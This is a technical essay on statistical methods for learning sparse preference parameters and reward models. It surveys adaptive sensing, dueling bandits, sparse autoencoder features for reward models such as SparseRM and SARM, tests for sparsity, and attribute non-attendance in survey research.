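An obvious improvement is to use the first half of the comparisons to find the relevant features and the second half to measure their weights. *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) examines this idea for numerical measurements z · θ with Gaussian noise of variance σ². The analyst may choose any z of length at most 1, and each choice may depend on all earlier results.

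Choosing measurements adaptively can reduce the worst-case parameter error by at most a logarithmic factor, ignoring constants. A good design fixed in advance has a worst-case error of order σ²kd log(d/k)/n, and Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that every adaptive scheme has a worst-case error of at least a constant times σ²kd/n. For the reward model with k = 100, the logarithm is 3. If the first half of the measurements identified the support, the second half could concentrate on it and reduce the error to 2σ²k²/n, an improvement by a factor of about 31, ignoring constants, but the lower bound rules this out in the worst case.

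Their proof supposes that each weight is independently either zero or some value μ, with probability k/d of being μ. The n measurements have a total squared length of at most n, so they can spend only n/d on the average feature. Any guess at the support then contains, on average, at least

k(1 − (μ/2σ)√(n/d))

mistakes, counting both missed and wrongly included features. Setting μ = (4/3)σ√(d/n) makes this k/3. Rounding each estimated weight to 0 or μ would give a guess at the support, so each mistake corresponds to a squared error of at least μ²/4. The total is 4σ²kd/(27n). An adaptive scheme could profit from concentrating on the relevant features, but with weights of this size it runs out of measurements before it has found them.

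The bound also holds for comparisons from Thurstone's model, which are the signs of such measurements. But its constant is loose. In units of σ²d/n, the bound is about 15 for k = 100, while soft thresholding with uncorrelated features has a worst-case error of 411. A developer with 2,048 features therefore can't use the theorem to work out how much adaptation could save.

Adaptive methods can help when the weights are larger. Arias-Castro and colleagues simulated the search for a single relevant feature among 512, using 64 measurements to find it and another 64 to estimate its weight. For weights near the critical size, which is proportional to √(d/n), the adaptive methods did about as well as a fixed design. Above that size, their error fell rapidly towards that of an analyst who knew the relevant feature from the start and used 64 measurements to estimate its weight.

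Concentrating the differences in the relevant features helps choices less than it helps numerical measurements. In the earlier case of standardised, uncorrelated features with 100 weights of 0.1, identifying the support takes about 22,000 comparisons. If the developer could then obtain pairs whose differences had the same total length but lay entirely in the 100 relevant features, each relevant difference would be about 4.5 times as large. A numerical measurement would then be worth 20 of the earlier ones, but a choice would be worth only about eight earlier choices, because the larger gaps make most answers predictable. With normally distributed differences, reaching a parameter error of 0.01 would take about 28,000 comparisons in total, compared with 49,000 if the developer kept using the original kind of pair and refitted the selected features. For an error of 0.001, the totals would be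 about 86,000 and 490,000.

### Choosing from existing pairs

A developer usually can't request two responses that differ in exactly 100 of a language model's features. *Constrained adaptive sensing* (Davenport, Massimino and colleagues, 2015) studies the case where the analyst has to choose measurements from a fixed set. In one example, the set is the rows of a Fourier matrix, each of which gives every feature a coefficient of the same size. No selection of rows can concentrate on the relevant features, and the worst-case error is at least σ²kd/n however large the weights are.

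The same menu works well when the signal is sparse in a different set of coordinates. In simulations with wavelets, where some Fourier rows are much more informative than others about a given coefficient, an analyst who knew the support could reduce the error by a factor of roughly d/k compared with random selection. Davenport and colleagues also give a practical procedure that estimates the support from the first half of the measurements, then solves a convex version of the A-optimal design problem to decide how often to use each item on the menu.

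The hidden features of a language model probably resemble the unhelpful menu, since two responses normally differ in all of them. If the differences were independent and normally distributed, the best of a million pairs would have a squared difference in the 100 relevant features about 1.8 times the average. With complete freedom to choose the differences, it would be 20 times the average. Developers have more control over features like length or the number of headings, because a writer can change one and leave most of the others alone.

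### Nearly consistent answers

Adaptation helps most when answers contain almost no noise. The smartphone buyer's weights make one extra point of camera quality worth 80 euros. Suppose an analyst knows only that this value lies between 0 and 200 euros, and asks whether the buyer would pay a given amount for the extra point. If the buyer always answers according to those weights, each question can halve the remaining range, and ten questions narrow it to about 0.2 euros. Ten evenly spaced prices fixed in advance would narrow it to about 18 euros.

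With σ = 1, this method can fail at the first question. That question offers the better camera for 100 euros more, which is a bad deal for this buyer, but the buyer accepts 48 per cent of the time. When that happens, halving discards the correct half of the range. The analyst would have to repeat each question many times, and more often as the price approached 80 euros.

Consistent answers help even when the learner doesn't choose comparisons adaptively. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion) studies a learner who sees pairs of random samples and is told which sample in each pair is preferred. If the preferences contain no noise, the error in the estimated parameter can shrink like 1/n, compared with 1/√n from the samples alone.

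### Learning while acting

A recommender system has to learn from options it shows to real users, so an uninformative choice wastes a question, and a bad option also makes the service worse for the user. In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm shows two options in each round and observes only which one the user prefers. Its regret is the utility of the best available option minus the average utility of the two shown, summed over T rounds.

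*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) analyses this problem for the Bradley-Terry model, with K new options in each round and d features per option. Its simpler algorithm discards options that are clearly not the best, then asks for a comparison of the two remaining options whose utility gap is most uncertain given the feature differences seen so far. The algorithm's regret over T rounds is at most of order d√T, up to logarithms. A more elaborate algorithm achieves √(dT log K), and no algorithm can guarantee less than order √(dT). At the √(dT) rate, ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.1 per round with 2,048 features takes about 205,000 rounds.

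Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, obtain the √(dT) rate for a wider class of choice models that includes Thurstone's. They also show that the lower bound remains √(dT) if only the better of the two options shown counts towards the regret. These results assume that each option's feature vector has length at most 1. If each feature can lie between −1 and 1, the vectors can be as long as √d and their lower bound rises to d√T.

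The main results on sparsity concern ordinary bandits, in which the algorithm shows one option and receives a numerical reward. With many options per round, regret grows as d√T without sparsity, and an algorithm that knew the support could achieve k√T. For a k-sparse θ with unknown support, *Sparse Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (Flynn, Olkhovskaya and Rognon-Vael, 2025) cites a rate of √(kdT), with a matching lower bound when an adversary chooses the options. The number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret is therefore proportional to d² without sparsity, kd with sparsity but unknown support, and k² with known support. With d = 2,048 and k = 100, sparsity reduces the number of rounds by a factor of about 20, and knowing the support reduces it by about another 20.

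Sparsity thus saves many rounds compared with the dense rate, but not knowing the support still multiplies the number of rounds by 20. In estimation from a well-spread sample, it multiplied the number of comparisons by only about four. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of rounds, whereas it raised the number of comparisons for estimation by only 23 per cent.

The difference comes from the options that the algorithm can show. Suppose there are 2,000 features in 100 blocks of 20, every option has exactly one feature from each block, and only one feature per block raises utility. Each round gives information about only 100 of the 2,000 features, so the algorithm has to work through 20 candidates in every block. A well-spread sample varies all the features in every comparison, so it tests them all at once. Coverage gets even worse once the algorithm has found good options, because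 it keeps showing similar ones. To collect data that meet the restricted eigenvalue condition, it would have to show options that it predicts users will dislike.

Sometimes the options are varied enough by themselves. Flynn and colleagues note that when options are drawn at random from a well-conditioned distribution, several algorithms have regret that grows only logarithmically with d. They analyze the case where an adversary chooses the options but the number of options is limited, and get a regret rate of √(KkT), up to logarithmic factors. So when each round has few options, sparsity can remove most of the dependence on d even in the worst case.

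Another approach is to explore for an initial period. *Navigating Sparsities in High-Dimensional Linear Contextual Bandits* (2025) analyses one such method, which uses the lasso and has regret of order K^(1/3)k^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithms, when the data meet the lasso's conditions. If K is small, this is below √(kdT) until T reaches about kd³, or 860 billion rounds for the reward model. Achieving this rate requires using k to set the length of the exploration period. Without k, the regret rises only slightly, to order K^(1/3)k^(1/2)T^(2/3). *Single Index Bandits* (2025) uses an l1 penalty and has a variant with regret of order kT^(2/3) that doesn't require knowing k or the curve that turns θ · z into an expected reward, provided the curve is increasing.

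Neither result is about duels. Saha and Gopalan point out that a duel is equivalent to a yes-or-no reward for a feature difference, so methods for estimating θ carry over. But the regret depends on the utilities of both options, and the rules for selecting them need a separate analysis. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson et al., 2015) doesn't provide that analysis either. Its options have no features, and the sparsity is in the table of pairwise win rates, where a few opponents are enough to tell the leading candidates apart.

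### Asking which features mattered

If finding the support takes so many comparisons, the analyst could ask people for it directly. With feature feedback, people give their answer and also mark the features that influenced it, for example by highlighting words in an article. When these marks are right, the estimator only has to fit k weights. For the reward model with k = 100, this would cut the number of comparisons by a factor of about four.

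Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak (2019), in *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback*, prove a corresponding result for ordinary bandits. Their algorithm starts with no features and adds each one when a user first marks it. In round t it shows a random item with probability 1/√t, so that users can mark new features. Otherwise it shows the item with the highest optimistic estimate, computed from the marked features alone. If a user who sees a random item marks any given relevant feature with probability at least p, the regret is of order k√T + 1/p², up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm does not require k or p as inputs.

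The second term comes from waiting for users to mark the relevant features. With k = 100 and p = 0.1, users have a 95 per cent chance of having marked every relevant feature after about 73 random items. The algorithm takes roughly 1,300 rounds to show that many. With p = 0.01, it needs about 760 random items and more than 140,000 rounds.

Oswal and colleagues tested the method on newsgroup posts, using words that people had marked as relevant in 50 articles. With 500 words as features, it had lower regret than a standard linear bandit algorithm, and its performance hardly dropped with all 47,781 words. But the rewards were simulated from the articles and their topics, so the experiment shows that people can identify words that indicate a topic. This may be easier than identifying what drove their own preference.

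Marking irrelevant features does limited damage. If users mark k′ of them, the first term of the regret becomes (k + k′)√T, so adding 100 false marks to 100 true ones would double it. Missing a relevant feature is more serious. An annotator who unknowingly favours long responses will never mark length, which violates the assumption that p is positive for every relevant feature. The algorithm then never includes length, and its regret can grow in proportion to T. In estimation, leaving out ten of 100 uncorrelated features, each with a weight of 0.1, keeps the prediction error at 0.1 or above, however many comparisons the developer collects.

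Choice surveys can help measure how often people misstate their reasons. A developer who doubts the marks can give marked features a smaller l1 penalty instead of excluding the unmarked ones. The model can then still include a feature that nobody marked if the choices strongly support it.

All of this requires features that people can recognise. No annotator can say whether the 1,317th output of Llama's last hidden layer affected a choice, so the reward model in our example can't use feature feedback until the developer replaces its 2,048 features with meaningful ones.

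## Choosing the features for a reward model

Changing a reward model's features can make the model readable, and it can also turn a dense preference parameter into a sparse one, or the reverse, because sparsity depends on how the analyst describes the options.

### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

Suppose a buyer cares only about cameras, with a weight of 0.5 on camera quality and zero on interface quality. A review site publishes two other numbers for each phone:

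s = (camera + interface)/√2

t = (interface − camera)/√2

Both descriptions contain the same information, because camera quality equals (s − t)/√2. The buyer's weights on s and t are 0.35 and −0.35. If one phone beats another by two points on camera and one point on interface, either description gives a utility gap of 1 and a choice probability of 0.73. But the parameter has one nonzero weight in the first description and two in the second.

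Moving from one description to the other rotates the axes by 45 degrees. For any rotation matrix U, replacing z with Uz and θ with Uθ leaves the gap θ · z unchanged. An unpenalized fit therefore makes the same predictions in both descriptions. So does a ridge fit, because a rotation preserves the length of θ. An l1 fit generally doesn't, because the rotation changes the sum of the absolute weights, which rises from 0.5 to 0.71 for this buyer.

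With 2,048 features, a random rotation turns a single weight of 1 into 2,048 nonzero weights of typical size 0.02, whose absolute values sum to about 36. Conversely, for any θ, however dense, some rotation puts the whole preference on one axis. Finding that rotation requires knowing the direction of θ, which is what the analyst wants to learn from the comparisons. Sparsity therefore saves comparisons only if the analyst can choose suitable features without already knowing that direction.

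A language model can compute the same function with its hidden features along different axes. If someone rotated the 2,048 outputs of Llama's last hidden layer, and rotated the next-word layer to match, the model would write the same text. Training may still favour some axes, since common optimisers scale the update for each weight separately. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) consider it unlikely that a model's activations have privileged dimensions. Even if training did favour an axis, there is no particular reason to expect it to match something annotators care about.

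### An l1 penalty on the last layer

Yao and colleagues nevertheless report that sparsity helps in these coordinates. They train only the last layer of the frozen Llama model and compare an l1 penalty of 0.5/√n with no penalty, averaging over five trials. They use two datasets, rm-static, which has 76,300 comparisons of machine-written responses, and SHP, which has responses written by people. The l1 fit has higher test accuracy at every sample size on both datasets. On rm-static, the reported gain is at least 3 percentage points, and the fit keeps about 92 features (4.5 per cent) at n = 800 and about 154 (7.5 per cent) at n = 3,200.

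An l1 fit contains zeros whether or not the true parameter does, so zeros alone are not enough to support Yao and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty selects "a small and informative subset of features". The share of nonzero weights also depends on the size of the penalty, which halves between n = 800 and n = 3,200.

An idealised calculation shows that we can learn little from these shares. It again assumes uncorrelated features, with a penalty 2.1 times the standard deviation of the noise in each slope. A penalty of 0.5/√n is this large if the root mean square of the feature differences is about 0.48. The calculation is only a rough guide with so few comparisons per feature, because it treats each weight separately.

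| | Kept at n = 800 | Kept at n = 3,200 |
|---|---|---|
| No feature matters | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 100 features matter, each with a weight of 0.1 | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| All 2,048 matter, with normally distributed weights and a θ of length 1 | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Reported for rm-static | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Reported for SHP | 4.2% | 7.2% |

A 100-sparse parameter and a dense one (with no zeros) give almost the same shares, and both are close to the reported shares. I chose the figure of 2.1 to produce this match, so the table is not evidence that the true parameter is dense.

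The gain in accuracy is better evidence of sparsity. In the same idealised case with n = 3,200, a fit without a penalty picks the response with the higher true utility about 68 per cent of the time. An l1 penalty raises this to 74 per cent if only 100 of the 2,048 features matter, and lowers it to 59 per cent if they all do. A ridge penalty leaves it at 68 per cent, because it shrinks every weight in the same proportion. If Llama's features were uncorrelated, a gain of 3 points would therefore suggest that the parameter is sparse.

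Correlation between features undermines this inference. When a few directions account for most of the variation in the features, an unpenalised fit also picks up noise in the other directions. Both l1 and ridge penalties discourage the large weights needed to change the predicted gaps along those directions, so either can raise accuracy even if θ has no zeros. The unpenalised baseline is also especially weak at these sample sizes, because below about 2d = 4,096 comparisons its likelihood usually has no finite maximum and the result depends on when training stops. A ridge penalty tuned on held-out comparisons would be a much more informative baseline, but Yao and colleagues don't report one.

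They do set a weight decay of 0.1, which in principle acts like a ridge penalty. In the usual implementation, each update shrinks the weights by the decay times the learning rate of 10^(−5), or one part in a million. One pass through 800 comparisons in batches of 16 takes 50 updates, so the weights shrink by about 0.005 per cent in total.

The zeros are hard to interpret if the frozen experiment used the same settings. An optimiser such as Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so 50 updates would move it by about 0.0005. Neither fit would then have come close to minimising its objective, and the starting weights would have largely determined the result. Ordinary gradient updates also rarely leave a weight at exactly zero, so the reported shares of zero weights would depend on the cut-off for counting a weight as zero.

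### Training the whole network

Yao and colleagues also fine-tune entire networks, still applying the l1 penalty only to the last layer. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, l1 | SHP, no penalty | SHP, l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

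The gains are between 0.8 and 1.3 points, but the l1 figures are for the best of the 13 penalties. For Pythia-70M on rm-static, the best single penalty gives a gain of 1.3 points, while a smooth curve fitted through all the trials peaks only 0.9 points above the baseline. Picking the best penalty is unlikely to explain all of the gains, since the l1 models beat the baseline over a wide range of penalties.

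Even if the gain were certain, we could infer little from it about people's preferences, because fine-tuning changes the features along with the weights. If training makes every feature ten times as large and every weight a tenth as large, the reward stays the same and the l1 penalty falls by 90 per cent. Training could also rotate the features until the reward depends on only one of them. Any reward the network can compute is therefore sparse in some version of its last layer, so zero weights there could come from the training method.

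### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A developer who keeps the network frozen needs coordinates that come from somewhere other than the preference labels. Sparse autoencoders learn theirs from the language model's activations on ordinary text. Given a hidden state h, the encoder computes a long vector

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then approximates h by W_d f + b_d. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an l1 penalty on f, so that only a few entries of f, called latents, are active for any one text. Each latent has a decoder direction, the column of W_d that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as legal advice or rudeness.

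If annotators care about a few such concepts, the preference parameter will be sparse in the latents. But an autoencoder 16 times as wide as Llama's last hidden layer has 32,768 latents, compared with 2,048 original features. If 100 latents matter, k log(d/k) + k is 679, about a third of the 2,048 for a dense fit to the original features. The advantage disappears once about 374 latents matter.

Estimating the weight of a rarely active latent also takes many comparisons. If a latent is active in 1 per cent of responses, the two responses in a pair differ on it about 2 per cent of the time, so only about 16 of 800 comparisons are informative. For a latent that is either 0 or 1, the standard error of its weight is then about 0.5. An analyst could easily miss a weight of 0.5, which is enough to raise a response's chance of being preferred from 50 to 62 per cent.

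### SparseRM: a small head on selected directions

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses three steps to build a reward model from an existing autoencoder and about 1,000 training comparisons.

1. Run each prompt and response through the frozen language model and take the hidden state of the last token at one intermediate layer. For each latent, calculate how much more often it is active in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Keep the 128 latents with the largest positive differences and the 128 with the largest negative ones.
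2. Describe each response by the inner products of its hidden state with the 256 decoder directions of those latents.
3. Train a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 512 units, to turn these 256 numbers into a score. The loss is zero once the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a set margin.

The result is sparse only in that it uses 256 directions. The inner products are normally all nonzero, and the network that combines them has about 130,000 parameters of its own, so the theory of k-sparse linear preferences doesn't apply directly.

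The tests cover safety (SafeRLHF), resistance to hostile prompts (Red-Teaming) and truthfulness (TruthfulQA). With Gemma-2-9B as the language model, SparseRM is the most accurate method on TruthfulQA and beats most of the alternatives on the other two. The alternatives adapt the language model to the same 1,000 preference comparisons and have over 100 times as many trainable parameters. The more relevant comparison is between methods that keep the language model frozen and differ only in the input to the small network. Accuracy is again in per cent.

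| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Latent activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The whole hidden state does at least as well as the selected directions on all three datasets. With about 1,000 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 points, so the two inputs are indistinguishable. Random directions lose only 1.4 to 2.9 points, which suggests that the information needed for these tasks is spread widely through the hidden state. Replacing the margin loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowers the score by nearly as much, 0.4 to 2.2 points.

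Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions are more useful when the reward model judges new kinds of text. They have a language model generate pairs of responses, discard the pairs that the reward model ranks the wrong way round, and train the language model on the rest. Filtering with SparseRM gives final scores of 79.9, 60.4 and 65.2 on the three benchmarks, compared with 78.7, 59.5 and 64.9 for the version using the whole hidden state. These gaps of 0.3 to 1.2 points are also within the margin of error, and each score is from the best of five training rounds.

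SparseRM shows that a frozen model and 1,000 comparisons can be enough for these fairly easy tasks. It doesn't show that the autoencoder reduces the number of comparisons needed, because the dense version uses the same 1,000 and the paper reports no results for smaller samples.

### SARM: one weight for every latent

The Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model (SARM) is closer to the linear model in our example. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) first train an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model as it processes a billion tokens of web text. They use only the activation at the end of each sentence, hoping to capture the meaning of a passage instead of single words. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the autoencoder has 65,536 latents and keeps the 192 most active for each input.

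They then discard the upper half of the language model and attach the encoder to the middle layer. The reward is a weighted sum of the latents at the last token of the response:

r = Σ w_i f_i

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on 80,000 comparisons. The encoder stays frozen, but the layers below it keep changing, so a response can activate different latents as training proceeds.

SARM has sparse features without a sparse preference parameter. At most 384 latents can affect any one comparison, but nothing pushes the 65,536 weights towards zero. A developer can see which latents raised or lowered a particular reward and can edit their weights. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weight of one safety-related latent, rewards for safe answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while other rewards hardly changed.

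The labels on the latents are less precise than this suggests. GPT-4o wrote them after seeing texts that activate each latent. One latent labelled "ethical considerations" activates on a stock invitation to ask further questions. The same sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". A readable label is also weak evidence of what a latent can do. Wang, Hu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.30, across 90 autoencoders, between how interpretable the latents were and how well they could steer a language model's output (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025).

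On RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, the largest SARM scores 73.6, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model. A version of SARM with a randomly initialised layer in place of the trained encoder scores 68.4, so the encoder's training matters. But Zhang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, an ordinary linear head on the same half of the language model.

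SARM's other tests suggest that the degree of sparsity has little effect on accuracy. In the smaller model, scores stay between 62.0 and 62.9 as the number of active latents rises from 48 to 240. The choice of layer matters far more, with scores ranging from 36.2 at layer 7 to 64.2 at layer 21. All these models use the full 80,000 comparisons, so SARM provides no evidence about small samples either.

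### Do autoencoder features help when data are scarce?

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this question, though on classification instead of preferences. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that answer the question from a language model's activations. For the autoencoder probes, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fit an l1 logistic regression on them. The alternatives used the raw activations and included ridge logistic regression, principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network.

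Kantamneni and colleagues imagine an analyst who picks a method for each dataset by its performance on validation data. They ask whether adding autoencoder probes to the analyst's options improves the test results. Comparing the best autoencoder probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would instead favor whichever kind had more variants.

On average, the analyst gained nothing from autoencoder probes at any of 20 training sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples, nor when one class was rare. With up to half the training labels flipped at random, the probes did no better than ridge logistic regression in a direct comparison. The result for small samples is the most damaging, because a good sparse basis should help most when there are few examples.

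The probes also did worse than ridge logistic regression on most of the eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did much worse on French translations of the texts. These results count against the suggestion in *SparseRM* that autoencoder directions generalize better to unfamiliar text.

Autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6 per cent of datasets when the autoencoder probes used the whole text and the ordinary probes used only its last token. When both used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

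These results may not apply to reward models, because whether one answer is better than another may depend on subtler concepts than these datasets contain. Better autoencoders could also change the conclusion, although newer designs brought only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study that found an advantage for autoencoder probes on safety data. Those probes used all the latents and the whole text, but the baselines used only the last token. For now, a developer with 800 comparisons has little reason to expect autoencoder features to beat ridge regression on the raw embeddings.

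### Named attributes

Another option is to score each response on attributes that people can name, such as accuracy, politeness or length. Multidimensional reward models are trained to predict human ratings of each attribute, and they combine the predictions in a weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues object that the ratings are expensive and that annotators differ in how they apply the scales. A language model can provide the ratings more cheaply. Even so, scoring both responses in 800 comparisons on 30 attributes takes 48,000 scores, and the developer needs 30 more for every response that the finished reward model evaluates.

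| | Raw embeddings | Autoencoder latents | Named attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 2,048 in our example | 65,536 in the largest SARM | Perhaps 10 to 50 |
| Correlation | Often strong, and removing it by rotation changes which weights are zero | Related latents tend to be active together | Often strong, because good responses tend to score well on everything |
| Cost before fitting | One run of the language model per response | The same, plus training an autoencoder if none exists (40 GPU-hours for SARM) | One score per attribute per response |
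| What they leave out | Anything the last layer doesn't represent | Anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and concepts it never learned | Anything nobody thought to list |

With few enough attributes, the developer doesn't need sparsity. In the easy case, where features are uncorrelated and choices are nearly even, an ordinary fit to 30 attributes has an estimation error of 120/n after n comparisons. It therefore needs 12,000 comparisons to reach an error of 0.01, while the 100-sparse reward model needs 164,000.

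However, more comparisons cannot remove the error caused by attributes the developer forgot. Suppose the missing attributes add 0.05 to the prediction error, and the embeddings contain everything relevant. If the parameter is 100-sparse in the embeddings, the 30 named attributes predict better than an l1 fit to the embeddings up to about 30,000 comparisons. They predict better than an unpenalised dense fit up to about 161,000. Beyond those points, more comparisons keep improving the embedding models but hardly help the model with named attributes.

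A developer can also use both kinds of features in one regression, leaving the named attributes unpenalised and applying a ridge penalty to the embeddings. With few comparisons, a strong penalty makes the model rely mostly on the named attributes. As data accumulate, the developer can use cross-validation to choose a weaker penalty, which lets the embeddings account for what the named attributes miss.

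## Checking whether preference data are sparse

A developer can check whether a few features predict new choices as well as all of them do, and whether the list of useful features stops growing as comparisons accumulate. But no finite set of comparisons can prove that a weight is exactly zero, because a small enough weight has almost no effect on the choices.

### Four tests on a developer's own comparisons

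The quickest test is to plot accuracy against the number of features kept. The developer fits the l1 model with a range of penalties, refits the model without a penalty on each selected set of features, and measures how often each refitted model predicts held-out choices correctly.

The two invented parameters from the previous section show how to read such a curve. One has 100 weights of 0.1, and the other has 2,048 normally distributed weights. The features are standardised and uncorrelated. The table gives the percentage of noisy choices that a model predicts correctly if it has the true values of the largest weights and sets the rest to zero.

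| Features kept | Sparse parameter | Dense parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.0 | 56.8 |
| 100 | 67.5 | 58.8 |
| 205 | 67.5 | 61.2 |
| 512 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,024 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| 2,048 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

Noise in the choices limits even a perfect model to 67.5 per cent accuracy. The dense curve flattens too, so dropping half of its features lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points. With 1,000 held-out comparisons, the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points, so the developer would probably not notice the loss. A plateau is therefore evidence of sparsity if it starts at 5 per cent of the features, but not if it starts at 50 per cent.

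When training data are scarce, estimating the weight of a weak feature can add more noise than signal, so accuracy can peak at a small number of features even if the true parameter is not sparse. Correlation between features has a similar effect, because one feature can stand in for many others.

The remaining tests require fits at several sample sizes. One compares the learning curves of l1 and ridge fits, each with its best penalty. Another counts the features that a fixed rule selects. In the next table, the rule keeps every feature whose estimated weight exceeds three standard deviations of its noise. Errors are shown as fractions of the error from setting all weights to zero. As before, the results for 800 comparisons are only a rough guide.

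| n | Ridge error, either parameter | l1 error, sparse | l1 error, dense | Features selected, sparse | Features selected, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 11 | 9 |
| 3,200 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 49 | 22 |
| 12,800 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 105 | 125 |
| 51,200 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 105 | 543 |
| 204,800 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 105 | 1,139 |

With 800 comparisons, ridge does slightly better than l1 even when only 100 features matter, because weights of 0.1 are too small to stand out from the noise, so a pilot study of this size can't rule out sparsity. With 12,800 comparisons, the l1 error is a third of the ridge error if the parameter is sparse, and larger than the ridge error if it is dense. If l1 clearly beats a well-tuned ridge fit, that is the best evidence of the four that sparsity saves comparisons, because it measures the saving directly. If ridge does better,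 that is evidence against sparsity only in these features, as the parameter may be sparse in others.

The number of selected features remains misleading at larger sample sizes. It grows under both the sparse and the dense parameter up to 12,800 comparisons, where the two counts are still close, and the sparse count levels off only after that. A developer whose count is still rising can't tell whether the parameter is dense or the sample is too small, so the rising share of features that Yao and colleagues' l1 fit kept is ambiguous. The rule for setting the penalty also has to stay the same across sample sizes. If the developer keeps the penalty itself constant or chooses it by cross-validation at each sample size, the count changes for reasons unrelated to the parameter.

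The last test splits the comparisons into random halves, ranks the features separately in each, and counts how many of the top 100 appear in both lists. Chance alone gives about five. With 12,800 comparisons in total, the expected overlap is about 79 for the sparse parameter and 15 for the dense one. With 102,400, it is 100 and 52. Enough data will therefore make much of the top 100 reproducible even when every feature matters, so a high overlap shows that the estimates are precise but not that lower-ranked features have no effect. A low overlap can come from near-duplicate features, if one ranks in the top 100 in one half and its near-duplicate does in the other, as in the earlier example of length and bullet points.

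The numbers in these tables are not suitable as cut-offs for real data, because real features are correlated. A developer can get better benchmarks by simulating choices on the actual feature differences, once with a sparse parameter and once with a dense one, both scaled to match the accuracy seen in the real data. Running the four tests on each simulated dataset shows what results sparse and dense preferences would produce with these features and this sample size.

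### People who ignore attributes

Economists who study surveys have asked a similar question about individuals for two decades. In a stated choice survey, respondents choose repeatedly between options described by a few attributes. Some respondents seem to base their choices on only some of the attributes, which Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues call attribute non-attendance. An ignored attribute has zero weight in the respondent's preference parameter.

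In *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, Hess and Hensher (2010) analysed the choices of 205 drivers in Sydney. Each driver made 16 choices between their current route and two hypothetical ones, then said which of five attributes they had ignored. The drivers named about one attribute on average, so they claimed to use about four of the five.

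For each attribute, Hess and Hensher estimated a separate weight for the drivers who said they had ignored it, rather than setting that weight to zero, which would have assumed the drivers' answers were accurate.

| Attribute | Drivers who said they ignored it | Weight, other drivers | Weight, drivers who said they ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flow travel time | 12.7% | −0.081 | −0.093 |
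| Slowed-down travel time | 15.6% | −0.100 | −0.058 |
| Running cost | 28.8% | −0.432 | −0.192 |
| Toll | 8.8% | −0.473 | −0.184 |
| Variability of travel time | 29.8% | −0.007 | −0.015 |

All five weights in the last column differ significantly from zero. Drivers who said they ignored the toll still gave it 39 per cent of the weight that other drivers did. Hess and Hensher suggest that these people may have found the attribute less important, or ignored it in only some of the 16 choices. For free-flow time and variability, the two groups' weights don't differ significantly.

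The alternative is to infer from people's choices which attributes they ignore. Hess and Hensher first estimated how each weight varies across drivers, then used Bayes' rule to work out which values were plausible for each driver given their 16 choices. If the plausible values are widely spread relative to their mean, the driver may be ignoring the attribute. Hess and Hensher conclude that some drivers do ignore attributes, that the inferred and stated patterns don't always agree, and that the inferred patterns fit the choices slightly better.

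Sixteen choices are too few, however, to estimate one person's weights precisely. With two options per choice and a standardised attribute, the standard error of a weight would be about 0.5, so an analyst can't reliably distinguish a driver who ignores an attribute from one who cares about it moderately.

Other models include zero weights explicitly. A latent class model divides respondents into groups, each with its own set of ignored attributes. With five attributes, there are 32 possible sets. *Models for Heterogeneous Variable Selection* (Gilbride, Allenby and Brazell, 2006) takes a Bayesian approach in which each consumer has their own set of relevant variables. Either approach can overstate the number of zeros if the model has no better way to represent people whose weights are small but nonzero.

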